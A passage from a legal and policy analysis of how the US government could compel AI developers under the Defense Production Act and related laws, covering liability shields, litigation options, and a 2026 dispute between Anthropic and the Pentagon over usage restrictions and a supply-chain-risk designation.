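### Section 707 and the pressure to obey

Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance", even if the order is invalid. A company that wrongly refuses an order has no similar protection, even if its legal theory was reasonable.

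Courts disagree about how much section 707 shields a company from liability. It most clearly covers claims from customers whose orders the company delayed. In *Hercules*, the Agent Orange litigation, a federal appeals court held in 1994 that the shield covers only liability that results from changing the order of contracts or allocating resources. Wilson disagreed with that ruling to the extent that it excluded all injury claims. After the 1994 ruling, the Supreme Court said that section 707 gives "immunity, not indemnity", so a company that still has to pay a claim cannot use it to recover the money from the government.

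This leaves it unclear whether the shield would protect an AI developer if an unrestricted model contributed to someone's death. The developer could argue that the harm resulted indirectly from complying with the order. The shield would help less against a claim that the developer had retrained the model carelessly, because the order did not require careless work.

The Office of Legal Counsel had predicted that section 707 would protect Sable from penalties, including contempt, under its consent decree. Wilson fined the company anyway because it had restarted without the California fire marshal's approval, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P*. A developer already under a court order, for example over customers' privacy, should ask the court to change that order before relying on section 707.

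The liability protection applies to orders, so a company that complies after a phone call may not be protected. *Eastern Air Lines* offers some protection to companies that follow informal requests to put military work first, but relying on it to remove a safety restriction would be risky. A company that has decided to comply should still insist on a written order.

### Refusing, or obeying and suing

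A company that refuses can argue at its own trial that the order was invalid. That has not always been possible under wartime laws. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers even though the trial judge had not considered whether the price rules were valid. Congress had sent such challenges to a special court. The price-control title of the 1950 Act used a similar system, but Title I does not. The invalidity defense works best before a judge issues an injunction.

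The best-known example of obeying an order while challenging it in court comes from the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A judge denied a restraining order the next day, but another granted an injunction three weeks later. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2, 55 days after the seizure order. Truman had not relied on the Defense Production Act, so the case is more useful as a guide to procedure than to Title I.

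California waited longer. It asked for an emergency order against the pipeline on March 16, 2026, and Wilson refused a week later. Its motion for an injunction in the separate suit against the Energy Department took 110 days from filing to decision.

| The company's choice | If the order is valid | If the order is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Obey under protest and sue | No offense, but it must keep performing | It can stop, but cannot undo what the government has done with the model |
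| Sue before the reply deadline, without delivering | No offense if it meets every deadline and obeys once it loses | It keeps the model and owes nothing |
| Refuse and wait | It may already have committed a crime, and an injunction is likely | No crime, but it may not know this for months |

Obeying under protest makes sense if the order demands priority access, because the developer can return to its normal schedule if it wins. If the order demands a model without restrictions, suing during the DPAS reply period is better. The developer would reject the disputed terms in writing, offer the model with priority on its regular terms, and ask the court for a restraining order the same day. It could also ask the Justice Department to delay enforcement until the judge rules. Government lawyers sometimes agree to this when a decision is only days away.

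An order to retrain a model gives the developer more time to challenge it in court, since the work would take weeks or months. The developer could start under protest and keep the new model on its own servers while the court considered the case. If the court had not ruled by the delivery date, the developer would have to hand over the model or risk prosecution.

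## The 2026 Anthropic dispute and penalties from outside the Act

Anthropic is the only leading AI developer known to have refused the government under threat of the Act, and the company never received an order under the Act. When it rejected Hegseth's demand in February 2026, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute is good evidence about when a threat to use the Act works and what officials can do instead, but it is little help in predicting how a court would enforce a rated order.

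### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had been satisfied with Anthropic as a supplier. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new internal military platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

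On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the clause a general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Exempting Anthropic would now have required an exception to a department-wide rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept exchanging draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, while both sides argued their case in public.

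Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

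Amodei refused on Thursday, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, restated the ultimatum on social media, threatening to end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He did not mention the Act, and AP reported that officials seemed to be backing away from using it.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, but he did not name a statute. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

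The government was therefore telling Anthropic, which it considered a security risk, to keep supplying the military for up to six months. That might have been a reason to use the Act, but Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael later gave an example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. An operation that depended on such a call would be hard to plan.

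Some opponents of the designation accepted part of this. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, agreed that a vendor able to restrict uses during operations is a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that usually supports Trump. He objected to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

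Anthropic banned the use of Claude for autonomous weapons mostly because it did not think the model was reliable enough when a mistake could be so serious. It also banned use for mass surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. Amodei added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

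A developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable, though the Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on surveillance, because it is for Congress to decide whether surveillance law is out of date. But that argument mainly supports buying from another company, as a buyer normally can when it dislikes a seller's terms. Companies can normally decline to sell their products for lawful uses they dislike.

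The Pentagon also told reporters that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, it was objecting on principle, and the bans on these uses would have had little practical effect on its work. Anthropic said the bans had not affected a single government mission.

The day after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and said it included three "red lines", two of which closely matched Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted a dispute over whether those terms only repeat existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. If they do, the Pentagon treated the two companies consistently. But if OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's were, it is hard to see why only Anthropic was a security risk.

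The Pentagon has since described the dispute more broadly. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes only two remaining restrictions, both narrower.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and the difference between them decided much of the litigation. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers similar acts by "any person" and says "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either law before this dispute, a 2025 order against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported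 Russian ties.

On March 9 Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The appeals court reasoned that the company faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have had judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

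#### The August ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and that it had imposed the penalties without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also held that a vendor that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" planning sabotage.

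The government's own records and concessions weakened its case. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

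The threat to use the Act also became evidence in Anthropic's favor. Lin reasoned that using the Act would have meant the company was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear that it would sabotage its own software. Officials who threaten to use the Act may therefore make a different penalty harder to defend later.

#### The September ruling

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. In his view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, is enough to meet the definition. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

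Lin had treated the two bans as purely contractual, but Katsas looked at the model's training. His reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since AI developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says it could also apply to an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it.

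The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one before her. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and removed Claude because of the contract dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order in which the same judges had already named the company's refusal as the impetus.

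Both explanations are probably partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic is a more convincing explanation for that.

#### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had applied a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the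 case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent makes rehearing more likely.

The court does not appear to have decided by December 5. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The September ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude.

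### What the designation cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Contracts with government agencies made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the agencies' share was also under 1% over those nine months, they paid Anthropic less than about $330 million.

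Anthropic was more worried about losing business from other government contractors. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

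The ban can affect customers outside the defense business because its limits are unclear. It covers the use of Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool built on Claude, or software a contractor's whole staff uses. Some contractors may decide it is easier to remove Claude everywhere.

Anthropic's actual losses are harder to establish. In October, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported the company's statement that the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business. In its prospectus, the company states only that it "may experience material revenue losses". This more cautious statement deserves more weight because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. Lin's injunction also stopped some of the measures after less than a month, so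 the March estimate covers a penalty the government never fully imposed.

The dispute did little to deter investors. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19. The appeals court cited an earlier valuation of more than $900 billion when it doubted the harm to the company's reputation. A rising valuation is weak evidence against such harm, because Anthropic might have grown even faster without the designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the fight could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, even if it wins in court.

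Even so, the lost business was far larger than any likely fine under the Act. The $200 million agreement alone was worth 1,000 times the $200,000 fine a court could probably impose for a single refusal. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defense contractors might not have survived the same treatment. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar penalties, so the designation may have made other companies more compliant even though it did not change Anthropic's position.

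### Why the government may have dropped the threat

No official appears to have explained publicly why the government dropped the Act from its ultimatum. The reasons below are inferences from the timing and from what the government did next.

Compelling a company to sell makes most sense when nobody else can provide the product, and Hegseth believed he had other suppliers. He had told Amodei that many vendors would accept his terms, and OpenAI reached an agreement within about a day after the deadline.

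The designation was also quicker and easier for Hegseth to control. If the Pentagon had sent an ordinary rated order on February 27, Anthropic would have had until March 20 under DPAS just to answer it. If the company had rejected the order, Hegseth would have depended on the Commerce and Justice Departments to enforce it. He could sign a designation himself, and he did four days after the February 27 deadline.

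A rated order would also have been an odd punishment. The government would have had to pay Anthropic, call its product necessary for national defense and rely on engineers who objected to the work. If officials mainly wanted to make an example of the company, as Lin found, blacklisting served that purpose much better.

Fear of losing a test case may also have mattered, but Hegseth went ahead with the designations even though they were legally risky too. The availability of other suppliers and the speed of the designation best explain the choice, because both would have favored it regardless of how officials saw their chances in court.

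Other suppliers were not perfect substitutes, though. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. In April Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. The government could get Mythos by asking, so it did not need to use the Act.

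A developer should therefore be careful about taking comfort from the case. The kind of leverage Baker described failed here partly because Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, and other developers might not be able to. If the military badly needed a developer's model and could neither replace it nor get it by agreement, blacklisting that developer would hurt the Pentagon more than the company, and using the Act would look much more attractive.

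The litigation is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a rated order. The appeals court's reluctance to second-guess the Pentagon during a war would help the government. Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it," which would help the company, particularly if the government asked for an injunction and had to show irreparable harm. Neither court had to decide whether Title I covers usage restrictions.

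### Two older laws with heavier penalties

The government has two other powers to compel production, and refusing to comply with either can bring up to three years in prison. One is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the law behind the military draft. The other is a wartime procurement power in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, formerly numbered section 2538. Either would also let the government take over a plant whose owner refuses an order.

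| | The Act, Title I | Section 18 | Title 10 wartime power |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can use it | When necessary or appropriate for national defense | When prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | In war or when war is imminent |
| What it can order | Materials, services and facilities | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Products or materials that the company usually makes or could make |
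| Maximum prison term | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |
| Fine stated in the law | $10,000 | $50,000 | The general federal limits |
| Likely maximum fine for a company, without a gain or loss calculation | $200,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Power to take over a plant | No | Yes | Yes |

A violation of either older law is a felony, so prosecutors would normally need a grand jury indictment. Section 18 punishes only willful refusal, while the Title 10 provision punishes anyone who "fails to comply" and does not mention willfulness. A court might well still require proof of intent before imprisoning an executive under the Title 10 provision.

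These powers are closely tied to ordinary rated orders. Commerce cites both laws as authority for DPAS, and the DPAS penalty rule lists the $50,000 fine and three-year prison term alongside the Act's own maximum. But section 18 requires the government to tell a company when an order is placed under that section. A developer that receives a rated order from the Pentagon should check for that notice, because a section 18 order could triple the prison term its officers face.

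Neither law expires with the Act. In January 1991, while the Act had lapsed, President George H.W. Bush issued Executive Order 12742, which delegated the powers under both laws to his cabinet about a week before the Gulf War began. If Congress lets the Act expire on December 11, the Pentagon could still use section 18 for some new orders.

#### Whether they cover software or services

Neither law mentions services, so neither fits a model that customers use over the internet. Title I of the Act covers services, and the Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information.

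The government would have a stronger case if it demanded a copy of the model. It could call the file an "article" under section 18 or a "product" under the Title 10 power. A developer would cite *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission* (2015), which concerned digital models of teeth that a company sent from Pakistan to Texas for making dental aligners. The federal appeals court that handles trade cases held that "articles" in the tariff law means physical things and does not include data sent electronically. The decision would not bind a court reading section 18, but both laws date from a time when an article was a physical object. The government would have a better chance with "product" because the word is looser.

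Section 18 is further limited to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military or atomic energy use. A commercial version of Claude would not qualify, though a model built only for the Pentagon might.

The Title 10 power depends on war or the threat of it. The provision does not require Congress to declare war, so the government could have argued that the fighting with Iran was enough. A court might not want to decide what counts as a war, and would probably give the President considerable latitude.

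Taking over a plant would be an awkward way to obtain a model. Section 18 applies to a facility "of such person", but many developers rent their computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, so officials might gain control only of a developer's offices. The power would be much more useful if the developer owned the data center that stored its model weights.

The courts have never had to apply section 18 to anything like this. In the 1952 steel case, Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions, and the Supreme Court treated that as a reason to rule against him. A President who wanted to take over an AI company's facilities would have to follow the statute's steps, starting with a formal order and the company's refusal of it.

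### Contracts, Executive Order 14372 and export controls

The government can punish a reluctant supplier without compelling it to do anything. It can usually end a contract for its own convenience, paying for work done, and it can decline to buy from the company again. It can also debar the company, which generally shuts it out of new contracts across the executive branch, often for up to three years. Officials must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and they may not use debarment as punishment.

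Willful failure to perform a contract is a ground for debarment. A developer that accepts a rated order and then deliberately delays the work is therefore more exposed to debarment than one that lawfully rejects the order at the start and so has no contract to break.

Executive Order 14372, which Trump signed on January 7, 2026, directs the Pentagon to identify defense companies that have bought back shares or paid money out to shareholders and that also perform poorly, invest too little in production or fail to give government work enough priority. Each company it identifies gets 15 days to propose a plan for improvement. If the plan is inadequate, the Pentagon may use the Act or the remedies in its contracts.

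The order does not add to the Act's penalties, because a President cannot create a crime or raise a fine by executive order. Its main targets are weapons makers that spend their profits buying back their own shares, and a developer that has not done this would not meet its test. The order does show that, seven weeks before Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, the administration was willing to consider using it to discipline a supplier.

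Export controls may be the government's most powerful tool. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers. Commerce later lifted the restrictions, and nothing public shows that it imposed them because of the Pentagon dispute. But Anthropic warned investors that it could happen again. A developer thinking about refusing the government would have to consider that export controls can take its main products off the market without a trial or a rated order.
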